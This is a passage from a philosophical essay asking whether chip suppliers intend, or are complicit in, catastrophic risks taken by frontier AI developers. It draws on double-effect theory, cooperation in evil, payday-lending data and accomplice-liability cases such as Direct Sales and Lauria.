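A plan may rely on harm even if a miracle could let it succeed without any, so the dependence test must apply to the agent's actual plan. The ordinary chipmaker also passes this stricter version of the test, because its money comes from a customer's payment and not from a real or apparent disaster.

The bomber could reply more subtly that he intends to hit people hard enough to make them look dead, and that their deaths are a further effect of the impact. FitzPatrick answers that two states of affairs are too close when one constitutes the other and does not merely cause it. The cave man's being blown to pieces constitutes his being killed, rather than causing him to die in some later event, and the same goes for people hit by lethal bombs. FitzPatrick compares this to archery, where nobody can aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target. By contrast, turning Foot's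 runaway tram only causes the death of the man on the other track, so the driver can aim at the turn without aiming at the death.

On FitzPatrick's account, the driver can be certain that the man will die without intending his death, provided that the death is a distinct event from the one he intends. FitzPatrick imagines a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, foreseeing that he will bleed to death. If she cuts him on Monday and he dies on Tuesday, she can intend the wound without intending the death. Events can be distinct even when they happen at almost the same time, as when a surgeon removes a cancerous womb and the fetus inside it dies. But a bomber who obliterates a whole area to kill one militant can't claim to intend only the destruction of the area, because destroying it constitutes destroying the people in it.

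By this standard, training a risky model is not close to the catastrophe. A training run adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Any deaths would normally come later, through something the model did or somebody did with it, and often after further decisions about where to release it and what to connect it to. Even if the model caused damage during training, the training and the damage would be distinct events. The sale is one step further from the catastrophe. A chipmaker can therefore intend both the sale and the training run without intending the catastrophe, even if the catastrophe were certain.

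That conclusion is correct, but it does little to improve the seller's reputation, because the same reasoning applies to the chipmaker that builds a cluster for the pathogen designer. Delivering a cluster doesn't constitute anyone's death either. The objection to that sale has to come from the proportionality condition or the rules about cooperation.

FitzPatrick allows one possible exception, which concerns other people's choices. Suppose a teacher fails a student, knowing that the university makes any student with a failing grade ineligible for financial aid. The grade constitutes the ineligibility, yet the teacher seems able to intend only the grade. FitzPatrick suggests that this is because the administration made the rule, and the teacher can say that he would prevent the result if he could. A chipmaker doesn't need the exception, because the catastrophe is a distinct event from the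 sale. It may still be tempted to say that it would prevent the catastrophe if it could, but critics can reply that it often can do something, by refusing an order or attaching conditions to it.

### Whom does the plan involve?

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the closeness problem by no longer asking whether the agent intends harm. In his version of the doctrine, a choice is harder to justify if the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement harms them. He called this direct agency. A terror bomber's agency is direct even if he doesn't need his victims to be dead, because he intends to bomb them and the bombs kill them. According to Quinn, such an agent offensively presumes that the victims are available for his purposes. Direct agency isn't always wrong on this view, but the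 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it needs a greater offsetting benefit than indirect agency that causes the same harm.

An ordinary chip sale is indirect agency with respect to bystanders, because the chipmaker involves only the developer, its own staff and its suppliers, and would earn just as much from the sale if no one else were around.

Users are a harder case, because a chipmaker's plans for growth may involve them. Developers buy accelerators to run models as well as to train them, and they need more as more people use their products. Suppose a developer releases a model it knows to be unsafe, and the model injures people while they are using it. They are harmed through the very involvement that the developer, and perhaps the chipmaker, was counting on. That looks like direct agency, at least by the developer, even though nobody wanted anyone to be injured. Quinn limits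 direct agency to cases where the agent violates someone's rights, so users who knew and accepted the danger might not count. A catastrophe could also harm many people besides the users, and the agency towards them would still be indirect.

Quinn's version also has problems. Fischer and colleagues describe Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date in the library without Sam there, and gets Sam to leave by lying about some music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack has wronged Sam slightly and deliberately involved him in something that led to his death, so he meets Quinn's definition, though his act is hardly comparable to terror bombing. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the precise aspect of the involvement that served Jack's purpose, which was Sam's absence and not his drive. But then the terror bomber can say that only the civilians' seeming to be dead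 served his purpose, which brings back the closeness problem.

FitzPatrick deals with Jack by reading Quinn as requiring the agent to foresee the harm. He thinks another case is more damaging. A bomber plans to demoralise an enemy government by destroying a city whose residents have left without the government knowing. Just before the raid he learns that they have returned, but he bombs the city anyway. Their presence adds nothing to his plan, so on Quinn's test his agency is indirect, yet the raid seems to belong with ordinary terror bombing. FitzPatrick can count the deaths as intended, because destroying a full city constitutes destroying its people.

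A chipmaker might sign a contract believing that a customer's work is safe, then learn before delivery that it isn't. Delivering the chips isn't itself an act of harming anyone, so the discovery wouldn't make a catastrophe part of the chipmaker's plan. But the chipmaker would need a much better reason to go ahead.

### The plans that companies really make

Monge and Hsieh are less troubled by the closeness problem because they think real plans rarely raise it. This is plausible. An air force plans a raid around bombs and targets, and there is no order it could give its crews that would make people seem dead while leaving them alive. FitzPatrick makes a similar point by quoting Anscombe, who says the facts about the means a person chooses "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit".

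Bennett reports a related suggestion by Gilbert Harman that people who have only ever thought of two effects as a single thing can't claim to intend one and not the other. Bennett replied that they can use this excuse again once they think of the distinction, even on a whim. A company with a legal department will probably have thought of it, so the excuse would still be available to the company.

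Judging intention by the seller's actual plan helps the chipmaker in an ordinary sale. The plan contains an order, a delivery and a payment, and nobody has to redescribe these steps to show that it doesn't include a catastrophe. This would help less if the company had named a particular training run in its forecasts and contracts and knew that run to be dangerous.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the closeness problem. A recent article, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, argues that the problem's strongest form is an unsolved dilemma. One difficulty is that a criterion of closeness can easily count too many effects as intended. McMahan, in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), describes a person whose only defence against an unjust and potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Aquinas's followers want to say that the defender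 intends only to incapacitate the attacker. But a criterion that counts the terror bomber as intending the civilians' deaths may also count the defender as intending the attacker's death.

That dispute largely doesn't apply to a chipmaker. It concerns harms that are almost inseparable from something the agent plainly intends, but a catastrophe that depends on what a customer does later is easily separable from the sale.

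Observers may still feel that the seller intends the catastrophe, especially if they already disapprove of the sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. They may say that a bystander who diverts a trolley to save five people only foresees the death of the man on the other track, but that he intends the death if he diverts the trolley to save a rare wildflower. Someone who thinks frontier AI training is reckless may be tempted to judge its suppliers the same way. Writing out the supplier's plan step by step is a better way to tell what the supplier intends.

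On that evidence, the chipmaker does not intend the catastrophe. Whether it intends the developer's training run is less clear. If the developer cancelled the run after paying, the chipmaker would keep the money but might never get another order. A chipmaker that counts on repeat orders is therefore counting on the developer to keep training models.

Carrying out a dangerous run puts people at risk with no later event needed, but this does not show that anyone who intends the run also intends the danger. FitzPatrick applies his account to harms. Extending it to risks would implausibly imply that a strategic bomber who drops a bomb beside a row of houses intends to endanger the people inside, and that a motorist who drives past a pedestrian intends to endanger the pedestrian.

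The part of the dependence test that concerns risk is more useful here. If the developer could train the same model safely and would still buy the same chips, the chipmaker's plan doesn't depend on the risk. The case is less clear if the developer buys so many chips only because it has decided to take the risk, and the chipmaker sought such a customer.

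## What changes when the seller seeks out the risky customer?

A chipmaker that only fills the orders it receives can say that it didn't choose its customers. It can no longer say that if it sends its best salespeople after a particular frontier developer, and people may then fairly ask what it wants from that developer.

A seller who seeks out risky customers might intend the sale, the customer's activity, the risk in that activity, or a catastrophe that results from it. The seller can intend one of these without intending the next. A motorcycle dealer intends to sell motorcycles, and he probably intends his customers to ride them, since people who never ride won't come back for a newer model. He doesn't intend them to be in danger, though he knows they will be, and he certainly doesn't intend them to crash.

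Suppose a developer starts training each new model before it has finished testing the last one, and will buy 100,000 accelerators this year. If it finished testing first, it would work more slowly and buy only 70,000. (Precautions don't always reduce demand, because testing also uses chips, but assume this one would.) The chipmaker knows all this and pursues the developer harder than any other customer.

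A critic could argue that the difference between intending and foreseeing now collapses:

1. The chipmaker wants the developer to train models, because it is counting on further orders.
2. It pursues this developer in particular because the developer takes risks that more careful ones avoid, and buys more chips as a result.
3. If the chipmaker's plan relies on the developer's taking risks, the chipmaker intends those risks.
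4. Someone who intends to expose people to a risk of catastrophe needs a much stronger justification than someone who merely foresees it, so the chipmaker can't excuse itself by saying that the danger was a side effect.

The critic doesn't have to show that the chipmaker intends the catastrophe, which would only spoil its plan.

### Wanting the customer to go ahead

A case in Grisez's essay on Catholic Bridge supports the claim that the chipmaker intends the training. Christine, who manages a staffing agency, hopes to supply temporary workers to an appliance company. The company also expects "hostesses" who will provide sexual services, but Christine wants nothing to do with prostitution. An executive suggests that she make an arrangement with an escort service, which the company would call directly. Her agency would only pass on the bills and payments, and the contract wouldn't mention hostesses.

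Grisez says that Christine still cooperates formally, because she intends the escort service to meet the company's requirements. Her disgust and the careful paperwork don't change what other people must do for her plan to work.

A chipmaker that counts on repeat orders likewise needs the developer to keep training models. Selling through a cloud company or a reseller wouldn't change this, just as the escort service's separate phone line doesn't change Christine's position. So the critic is right that the chipmaker wants the training to happen. But Grisez considers prostitution wrong in itself, and training a model is not, so wanting the training is not enough alone to make the chipmaker a formal cooperator in wrongdoing.

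It also matters whether the developer had already decided to rush. A chipmaker that talked a careful developer into skipping its tests would be an instigator, not just a cooperator, and moral theologians would accuse it of scandal.

Aquinas drew a similar distinction about lending at interest, which he considered a sin by the lender. In *Whether it is lawful to borrow money under a condition of usury?* he says that nobody may induce a man to lend on those terms, but that a person in need may borrow from someone who already does it for a living. The borrower makes use of the lender's sin without consenting to it, and is pleased by the loan, not the interest. A chipmaker could say that it, too, only makes use of a developer's existing habits. But Aquinas requires the borrower to have a good purpose, such as relieving his own or another person's need, and a company trying to increase its chip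 sales is not obviously in need.

### Payday lenders and their best customers

Monge and Hsieh apply double effect to payday lending, a business that seems to depend on its customers' troubles. Payday lenders make small loans that borrowers must repay in full when their next wages arrive. Many can't afford to, so they pay a fee and borrow again. Monge and Hsieh argue that lenders intend this cycle of debt because their profits depend on it. This answers a defense the lender could offer, that it intends to lend money for a fee and merely foresees that some borrowers will get stuck.

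Their figures come from a 2013 study by a US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, of about 15 million loans from shops in 33 states. The median loan was $350, and the median fee was $15 for every $100 borrowed, typically for two weeks. The average annual rate was 339%. (Monge and Hsieh call this the median, but the median was 322%.) Over twelve months, 48% of borrowers took out more than ten loans, counting each renewal as a new loan, and paid three quarters of all the fees. The third of borrowers who took out six or fewer paid 11%.

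A lender with these customers would lose most of its revenue if everyone repaid after a few loans. The real share of fees from frequent borrowers may be somewhat lower than the bureau found, because it followed people who had a loan in the first month of the study, and frequent borrowers were more likely to have one. Fees also aren't the same as profits. Still, the share would have to be far lower before a lender could comfortably do without its most indebted customers.

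Few people would choose to pay the lender's rates for convenience. The CFPB reports that most borrowers usually took out a new loan on the day they closed the last one or shortly afterwards, and that the median borrower was in debt for 199 days of the year. The lender might answer that it wants regular customers in the way a barber does, and would be delighted if people borrowed twenty times a year purely for convenience, but it has to plan for the customers it has. The repeated fees that drain the borrower's income are also the money the lender earns, so it is hard to see how the lender could aim at collecting the fees and only foresee the harm to the borrower.

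Unlike the lender's revenue, the chipmaker's revenue isn't itself anyone's injury. The developer's habit of training its next model before it has tested the last corresponds to the debt cycle, and accounts for 30,000 of the 100,000 chips. The chipmaker may need that habit, as the lender needs repeat borrowing, without needing anyone to get hurt. It may not even need the habit. If it could manage well on an order of 70,000, it does better because of the developer's haste, but its plan doesn't depend on it.

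### When the danger is what pays

To show that the chipmaker intends the risk, the critic needs cases in which people intend a danger, not cases of mere carelessness. Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, describes a medical researcher who studies a toxin at extremely low doses by releasing it into the water supply and tracking disease rates. She may hope that nobody falls ill, perhaps because she wants to prove that the dose is harmless. But she still intends people to be at risk, because she can't learn anything unless they are exposed. Hughes contrasts her with the operators of a factory whose pollution endangers its neighbours. They foresee the risk, but it doesn't help them make or sell anything.

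Monge and Hsieh also use the researcher, and add a banker who takes large risks, relying on a government bailout. Risky investments tend to pay more because they are risky. The bailout lets the bank keep the extra return while taxpayers cover the losses, so the danger to taxpayers is part of how the banker expects to make money. Like the researcher, the banker can sincerely hope that the worst never happens. So a chipmaker's dread of a catastrophe doesn't prove that the risk is unintended.

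Hughes defends the distinction between intended and merely foreseen risks with Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. The researcher uses the people who drink the water, because their exposure serves her purpose. The factory's managers may care far too little about their neighbours, but they don't use them. Hughes also suggests a practical way to tell the two kinds of risk apart. A factory manager could draw up the whole production plan without thinking about what the pollution does to anyone, but the researcher couldn't form hers without considering people's exposure to risk and counting it as useful.

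A chipmaker that seeks out a careless developer can rely on the developer's risky conduct without intending the risk, so the critic is wrong to infer one from the other. The chipmaker's sales team has certainly thought about the developer's haste and counted it as useful, because it sells 30,000 extra chips. But those sales don't depend on the danger. If untested models all turned out to be harmless, the developer would train just as quickly and buy just as many chips. Similarly, a factory saves the price of a filter whether or not its fumes hurt anybody. In both businesses the money comes from leaving out the precaution, and the danger is a further effect of leaving it out.

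In some sales, the danger itself is a source of profit. Hughes imagines a couple who reach a mountain cabin in a storm and find they have forgotten the truffles for their dinner. A courier has plenty of work on safer roads but agrees to drive up for 50% more than the usual price. Hughes argues that the courier intends the risk, because the extra pay is the only reason to make this trip and taking the risk is how the courier earns it. The couple intend it too, because when both parties know that one of them is taking a risk solely for a premium, they jointly intend the risk as the means of earning it.

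A chipmaker could be in the courier's position if other suppliers had refused to deal with the developer because they thought it too dangerous. Suppose the chipmaker seeks the business because it can charge double. The premium exists only because of the danger, since the other suppliers would return and the price would fall if the developer became safe. By Hughes's reasoning, the chipmaker intends the risk as a means to the premium. It also has less of an excuse than the courier, who is the person in danger and is paid for it.

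Hughes thinks some people can accept hazard pay without intending the hazard. A second courier charges the same extra 50% to take medical supplies up the same road to a clinic. This courier may be driving to help the patients, and may insist on the extra money only because the deal would be unfair without it. Hughes compares this courier to someone who will join a camping trip only if there is coffee every morning, but who isn't going camping to get coffee. In a later article, *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, he argues that a job with significant physical risk must have some social value beyond satisfying people's ordinary preferences, including the preference for money. The chipmaker could say that it supplies the dangerous developer for the sake of medical research and charges double as a fair condition. But it has never sought out medical researchers who could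 pay only the normal price, which makes this explanation less believable.

### Wanting a choice that is wrong in the circumstances

A chipmaker that doesn't charge for danger may intend nothing worse than a hasty training run, but even that could be wrong to intend. *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* (Watt, 2021) discusses a spy who needs to distract an enemy soldier and lets him see a lever. The soldier believes the lever will release gas and kill innocent civilians, but it does nothing. Suppose the soldier has no wish to kill anyone. He likes pulling levers and is indifferent to the deaths he thinks will follow.

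The spy intends only that the soldier pull the lever, an act that is not wrong in itself. Yet Watt argues that the spy cooperates formally in evil. Given what the soldier believes, he has no adequate reason to pull the lever, so his choice is wrong in the circumstances, and the spy invites that choice knowing what the soldier believes. Watt would judge the spy differently if the soldier thought he was diverting the gas away from a more crowded part of the city, because the soldier would then have a reason that might justify the deaths he expected.

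Watt's argument helps to settle whether anyone can cooperate formally with recklessness, which Grisez's account leaves unclear. A developer that wants to train a model is like a man who wants to pull a lever. If it believes that the run could kill many people, and has no good enough reason to risk it, its choice to go ahead is wrong even though it doesn't want anyone to die. A chipmaker that knows this and intends the run intends a wrongful choice. The critic therefore only has to show that the chipmaker wants the run to happen, not that it intends the risk, and a chipmaker that pursues the developer for repeat business does want the run to happen.

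I put more weight on this argument than on the critic's original one, but it applies to fewer developers than it may seem to. Watt's soldier expects to kill people and has no excuse. A developer may sincerely think that its run is safe, or that the danger is worth accepting because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. If the developer is wrong, the chipmaker may still be seriously at fault for helping, but it hasn't invited anyone to act as the soldier does. The soldier also thinks the deaths are certain, while the developer thinks they are only possible. A choice isn't reckless just because it could end in a death, since people drive for quite trivial reasons despite the small chance of killing somebody.

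Watt gives two contrasting cases that a seller might try to use. In one, she dictates a letter reprimanding a colleague, knowing that her secretary dislikes him and will type it with spiteful glee. This is acceptable because the secretary also has good reasons to type the letter. By the same reasoning, it is acceptable for a chipmaker to want a well-justified training run even if the developer's founder is partly motivated by vanity. In the other case, somebody serves a drink to an angry drunk to stop him from making a scene. The drunk has no excuse for drinking more, but his getting drunk doesn't further the server's purposes.

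A chipmaker that goes looking for the developer can't compare itself to the person serving the drunk, though it could if a government, say, had pressured it to supply the developer. Watt has in mind people who give in to a threat, and she distinguishes going along with a bad choice from instigating one. The comparison also fails because the chipmaker profits from what the customer does next.

### "We would be just as glad if it were safe"

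The chipmaker will probably reply that it wants the developer's money and would be just as glad if the developer trained its models safely. This may well be true, and it shows that the chipmaker doesn't want danger for its own sake. But the payday lender would also be glad if its borrowers were comfortable and kept coming back. It is easy to welcome safety when it costs nothing, but in the example it costs the chipmaker an order for 30,000 chips.

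A better test is whether the chipmaker's plan would still work if the developer made its work safe, and so worked more slowly and needed fewer chips. If the chipmaker would accept a smaller order of 70,000 chips, it benefits from the developer's carelessness without relying on it. If it would drop the customer or try to talk it out of testing, it was relying on the carelessness. A fall in revenue alone doesn't show such reliance, because every seller would rather sell more.

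The philosopher Frances Kamm would object that a person's plan can depend on an effect that the person doesn't intend to bring about. *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes her example of a host who throws a party to have fun. The party will leave a big mess, and the host wouldn't hold it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her friends to feel indebted and help. She therefore holds the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. She would cancel it if she didn't expect them to feel this way, which the dependence test would count as evidence that she intends their sense of debt. Kamm thinks she doesn't intend it, because her goal is to have fun and her friends' sense of debt only removes an obstacle to that.

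Similar reasoning can apply to the chipmaker. Suppose it wants to bring out a new chip, but the factory won't start production for an order of fewer than 100,000. The developer's haste makes the order large enough. The chipmaker goes ahead because the developer will skip its tests, but not so that the developer will skip them.

Kamm rejects the simple test of what people would do if the effect were absent, and instead adapts a test for intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend a result look for means of producing it, try another way if the first one fails, and rule out other plans that conflict with it. Kamm's host needn't do any of this. She hasn't studied how to make people feel guilty, and she could tell her guests to leave the dishes alone without inconsistency.

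Liao argues that someone can intend a result without looking for a means to it or being willing to try again. In one example, a man at a party asks his mortal enemy to pass a tray. The enemy notices that it contains nuts to which the man is deathly allergic, and passes it. The enemy wasn't looking for a way to kill the man, and might not try again if the man declined the nuts, but he clearly intends to kill him. So the chipmaker can't prove that it didn't intend harm by pointing out that the developer contacted it first.

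Bratman's signs are more useful as evidence that somebody does have an intention, and a seller pursuing a customer may show all of them. It might search the market for developers that skip their tests, offer a better price when one hesitates, and turn down any contract whose schedule leaves time for testing. That seller is more like another host in Liao's article, who throws a party so that his friends will feel indebted and vote him onto the board of a country club.

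Liao also doubts that Kamm's distinction makes much moral difference. He describes a man who invites a very wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant, expecting the friend to insist on paying. The man's purpose is for them to have a good time together, yet he seems to be taking advantage of his friend, even if he has resolved not to mention the bill. A chipmaker that goes ahead because its customer is careless takes advantage of the carelessness, and any harm may fall on people who had no part in the deal. Watt raises the possibility of a rule for such cases, under which we may not choose a plan whose success depends entirely on our provoking another person's wrongdoing, whether or not we intend the wrongdoing. Under that rule, a chipmaker that had made a developer careless couldn't rely on Kamm's distinction, though one that had merely found a careless developer might still be able to.

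### Five forms of pursuit

A chipmaker can pursue the developer by advertising to it, giving it priority when chips are scarce, working with its engineers, financing its purchases, or lobbying against safeguards that would slow it down. In each case we can ask whether the plan would still work if the developer finished its tests and bought 70,000 chips instead of 100,000.

Ordinary advertising easily satisfies the doctrine. A campaign that tells every developer how fast a new chip is will work about as well if some of them are careful. Aquinas says that a borrower gives the usurer an occasion for lending, not for charging interest. Similarly, an advertisement gives a developer an occasion to train models, not to train them recklessly. But suppose the chipmaker offers a discount to any developer that begins training within a month, knowing that none of them could finish its tests by then.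 Hughes holds that it is wrong to invite people to do something that hardly anyone would do without a wrongful motive. People have many innocent motives for buying chips, but no developer could accept this offer without cutting its tests short. The discount works only if developers do this, so the chipmaker intends them to do it.

Priority allocation is a more obvious favour than an advertisement, but it may be weaker evidence that the chipmaker relies on the developer's haste. When chips are scarce, the 30,000 that a slower developer didn't need would go to the hospital group or the cloud company, perhaps at nearly the same price, so the chipmaker would lose almost nothing. In a glut, it would have nobody else to sell them to. But the chipmaker does rely on the developer's haste if it gives the developer priority so that the developer will be the first to train something startling and frighten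 its rivals into ordering more chips. Careful testing could then spoil the plan even if the chipmaker had sold every chip it made.

When the chipmaker's engineers work on the developer's training run, they intend the run to succeed, but what they intend about its safety depends on the particular job. If they make the chips exchange data more quickly, their work would be just as useful in a carefully tested run. But suppose the developer's software pauses training whenever the model behaves strangely, so that someone can investigate, and the two companies agree to remove the pauses to meet a deadline. The engineers then intend to remove a precaution, and since both companies know why they are removing it, they intend this jointly. If the developer restored the pauses, it would undo the engineers' work. One project could easily include both jobs, so a single verdict on the whole partnership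 would be a mistake.

Engineers who are worried about a training run might suggest a smaller one. But Watt says that someone who urges a violent criminal to shoot at his victim's legs cooperates formally, because he intends the criminal to do something wrong, even though it is less wrong than what the criminal had planned. Telling people what not to do is different, so an engineer may urge the developer not to train its largest model. But if he recommends a medium-sized run that he also considers reckless, and intends the developer to follow his advice, Watt's objection applies.

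If the chipmaker lends the developer the price of the chips, it may get its money back only if the developer's next model sells. Whether its plan still works if the model is delayed depends on the terms of the financing. A patient shareholder could wait for the tests, and might even insist on them to protect the investment. But if a loan falls due in December and the developer can repay it only by releasing a model in the autumn, both companies have a reason to skip the tests.

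Grisez shows how a financial stake can change the moral character of the same outward act. Two police officers, George and Jane, have orders to keep anti-abortion campaigners away from women approaching a clinic. Jane opposes abortion and obeys only because she fears losing her job. George has invested in the clinic and wants the women to go through with their abortions. On Grisez's assumption that abortion is wrong, George cooperates formally and Jane only materially. A chipmaker that owns part of the developer has a motive something like George's, since it wants the training runs to go ahead.

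For Aquinas, a financier's guilt doesn't depend entirely on what the financier wants. He says that someone who entrusts money to a usurer shares in the guilt if the usurer has no other means of practising usury, or if the depositor hopes for a bigger profit from the usury. Leaving money for safekeeping with a usurer who already has plenty is no sin. By that standard, a chipmaker that funds a reckless run when nobody else will bears serious blame, even if it would have been happy to see the money spent on testing.

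The financier also resembles Monge and Hsieh's banker, since a catastrophe would cost far more than either company could pay and the public would bear most of the loss. But the banker's investments pay more because they are risky, whereas the developer's model wouldn't earn less merely because it was safe. So a chipmaker that finances the developer may rely heavily on the developer's haste without intending the danger.

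Lobbying is the hardest form of pursuit to defend. Suppose a legislature considers a bill that would make every developer finish testing one model before training the next. The bill would make the work safer, with some loss of speed and chip demand, so the question about the chipmaker's plan is no longer hypothetical. If the chipmaker fights the bill to protect demand for its 30,000 chips, it is trying to rule out something that conflicts with its plan, which is one of Bratman's signs of intention. It also can no longer claim that it would prevent a disaster if it could.

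A company can have honest reasons for opposing such a bill. It may believe that the tests don't detect anything important, or that only the largest developers could afford them. One way to check is to ask whether it would support a different rule that gave the same protection without reducing its sales. If it would, it doesn't want the danger. But it may still want developers to keep skipping their tests, and Watt's argument applies to that wish whenever the developers know they have no good excuse.

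Lobbying also affects developers that the chipmaker never pursued. Some may skip their tests only because they expect their competitors to do the same, and would welcome a law that made everyone slow down. A chipmaker that helps defeat such a law is helping to push these developers into recklessness they would have preferred to avoid, so it can't say, as Aquinas's borrower can, that it only makes use of what others were already willing to do.

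## When do courts infer a seller's intention from its sales?

Judges have to infer a seller's intention in dealing with a dangerous customer from prices, order books and sales methods, whereas philosophers can stipulate it. Judges have never fully agreed on what they need to find.

Someone who supplies a criminal is an accomplice under the purpose standard only if he means to help the crime succeed. The knowledge standard requires only that he supply the goods knowing what the buyer will do with them.

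Learned Hand, a federal judge in New York, gave the purpose standard its best-known American wording in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni had sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. The prosecution wanted to hold Peoni responsible for Dorsey's possession of the notes, but Hand refused. He wrote that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and act with the aim of making it succeed. Peoni already had his money, and it made no difference to him whether Regno spent the notes or sold them. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on Hand's wording again in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

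English judges have been more willing to convict sellers based on what they knew. In National Coal Board v Gamble (1959), a weighbridge operator at a colliery told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to take the coal away. The court held the Board guilty of aiding the offence, though the operator had no reason to want an overloaded lorry on the road. Patrick Devlin, one of the judges, said that a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be an aider and abettor even if he doesn't care whether the victim lives or dies.

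Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, cites Devlin's remark in discussing a case called Gun Trader. A trader knows that a customer is looking for a gun to kill someone. She doesn't particularly want the victim to die, but she sells the gun, and the customer commits the murder. In English law she is guilty of murder too, although she neither killed anyone nor intended to. (Lawyers in both England and the United States still dispute exactly what state of mind an accomplice needs.)

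Purpose corresponds roughly to what the doctrine of double effect calls an intended effect, and knowledge roughly to a merely foreseen one. Hand's word "wishes" suggests desire, but people also intend means they dislike, as Grisez's staffing manager does. People can also foresee that something might happen without knowing that it will. A chipmaker may think that a frontier developer could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't know this in the way the trader knows about the murder. So the chipmaker usually wouldn't be liable even under the stricter English standard.

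If the trader sells only for profit, Grisez would class her with his gun store owner, as a material cooperator who can hardly justify the sale. English law also forbids the sale but, unlike the doctrine of double effect, gives her the same label as the killer.

### Sugar, morphine and a telephone answering service

American judges worked out much of the law on suppliers in cases about fairly ordinary businesses. The defendants in United States v. Falcone (1940) had sold large quantities of sugar, yeast and cans to people distilling liquor illegally. Judge Hand, in the court of appeals, thought suppliers who knew this were liable only if they also had some stake in the distillers' success.

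The Supreme Court also ruled for the suppliers, who were charged with conspiracy, but on narrower grounds. According to the California Court of Appeal's review of the earlier cases in *People v. Lauria* (1967), the suppliers' knowledge of the illegal use did not prove that they had joined a conspiracy, and the evidence about quantities was too vague to show that they knew of one.

Three years later, the Supreme Court upheld a conviction in Direct Sales Co. v. United States. The company sold drugs by mail, and one of its customers was a doctor in a small South Carolina town who supplied addicts. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. This one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 to 360 times as much morphine. Direct Sales had encouraged him with special discounts and high-pressure selling, and it continued after law enforcement officials warned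 it about such sales.

The Court reasoned that morphine lends itself to illegal use much more readily than sugar does, which makes it easier to show both that the seller knew the buyer's plans and that the seller meant to further them. It did not say that knowledge was enough, and in this case it also found "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation".

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service that several prostitutes used. A policewoman signed up and hinted broadly that she was a prostitute too, and Lauria's office manager assured her that the service was discreet. When she complained to Lauria that missed calls had cost her two customers, he defended the service and said that his business was taking messages. After his arrest, he protested that a rival had 60 to 70 prostitutes among its customers, while he had only nine or ten. He told the police that his service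 tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. He admitted knowing that one of them, who paid for 500 calls a month, was a prostitute, because he had been her client.

The court had no doubt that Lauria knew what the women were doing, but it found no evidence that he intended to further it. Nobody had shown that he charged them more than other customers or did an unusual amount of business with them, and nurses and nightclub entertainers might also need someone to take calls at odd hours. Lauria was in a similar position to a chipmaker that supplies a cloud company, except that he knew which of his customers were breaking the law.

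### What the signs have in common

The California court identified three circumstances in which a judge or jury can infer a supplier's intent from the supplier's knowledge. The discounts in Direct Sales suggest a fourth.

| Sign of intent | A case that showed it | A chip sale that might show it |
|---|---|---|
| A stake in the buyer's venture | An English landlord let a room to a prostitute from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. at a grossly inflated rent | The chipmaker charges double because other suppliers think the buyer is too dangerous |
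| No lawful use | A California wire service sold racing information that only illegal bookmakers needed | The chipmaker builds a cluster that is useful only for designing a pathogen |
| Volume out of line with lawful demand | A country doctor bought over 300 times the usual amount of morphine | A small laboratory orders far more chips than any project it can describe would need |
| Active promotion | Direct Sales offered the doctor discounts and pressed him to buy | The chipmaker offers a discount that no developer can accept without skipping its tests |

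These signs work much like the dependence test, because in each case the seller would lose a particular benefit if the buyer gave up the wrongdoing. The landlord couldn't have charged an ordinary tenant that rent. If the doctor had gone back to treating ordinary patients, Direct Sales would have lost more than 99% of his orders.

Showing that a seller would lose business if its buyers obeyed the law does not prove intent by itself, because the sugar sellers in Falcone would also have lost large orders from the distillers. The case against Direct Sales is stronger because the company worked to create the demand. Its discounts and sales pressure made sense only if the doctor bought far more morphine than his patients could need.

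An ordinary sale to a frontier developer shows few of these signs. Training large models is a lawful business that needs enormous numbers of chips, so even a very large order is weak evidence of the chipmaker's purpose. Lending money to the developer or buying its shares gives the chipmaker a stake in the venture in the everyday sense, but the courts looked for a special interest in the illegal part of the buyer's business. A lender doesn't have that interest if it would earn just as much from a careful developer.

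The California court also allowed a second inference, which does not depend on the seller's interests. If the crime is serious enough, knowledge alone may justify inferring that the supplier intended it. The court gave the example of someone who sells gasoline knowing that the buyer will make Molotov cocktails for terrorism. It also cited the English conviction of a supplier who sold oxygen-cutting equipment to a man he knew would use it to break into a bank. The court refused to extend the inference to misdemeanors, such as the prostitution offense in Lauria's case, and left open whether it applies to every felony.

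The seriousness of a crime is an odd guide to whether a seller intends it. A gasoline seller who charges the usual price has no more reason to want a firebombing than Lauria had to want prostitution, and a decent person would want it much less. The court instead appeals to duty, saying that people have a much stronger obligation to dissociate themselves from serious crimes than from petty ones.

This reasoning is closer to the proportionality condition than to a finding of intention. The profit on a can of gasoline may excuse helping with a trivial offense but not with a massacre, whether or not the seller wants anyone to die. By the same reasoning, a chipmaker that knowingly supplies the pathogen designer acts wrongly. The argument is less useful against a chipmaker that only suspects its customer of being careless, since the court's examples all involve "positive knowledge" of a crime.

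### Chemicals for Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses thiodiglycol in dyeing, but the chemical is also a precursor of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and against its own Kurdish citizens. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes, and after two appeals his sentence was sixteen and a half years.

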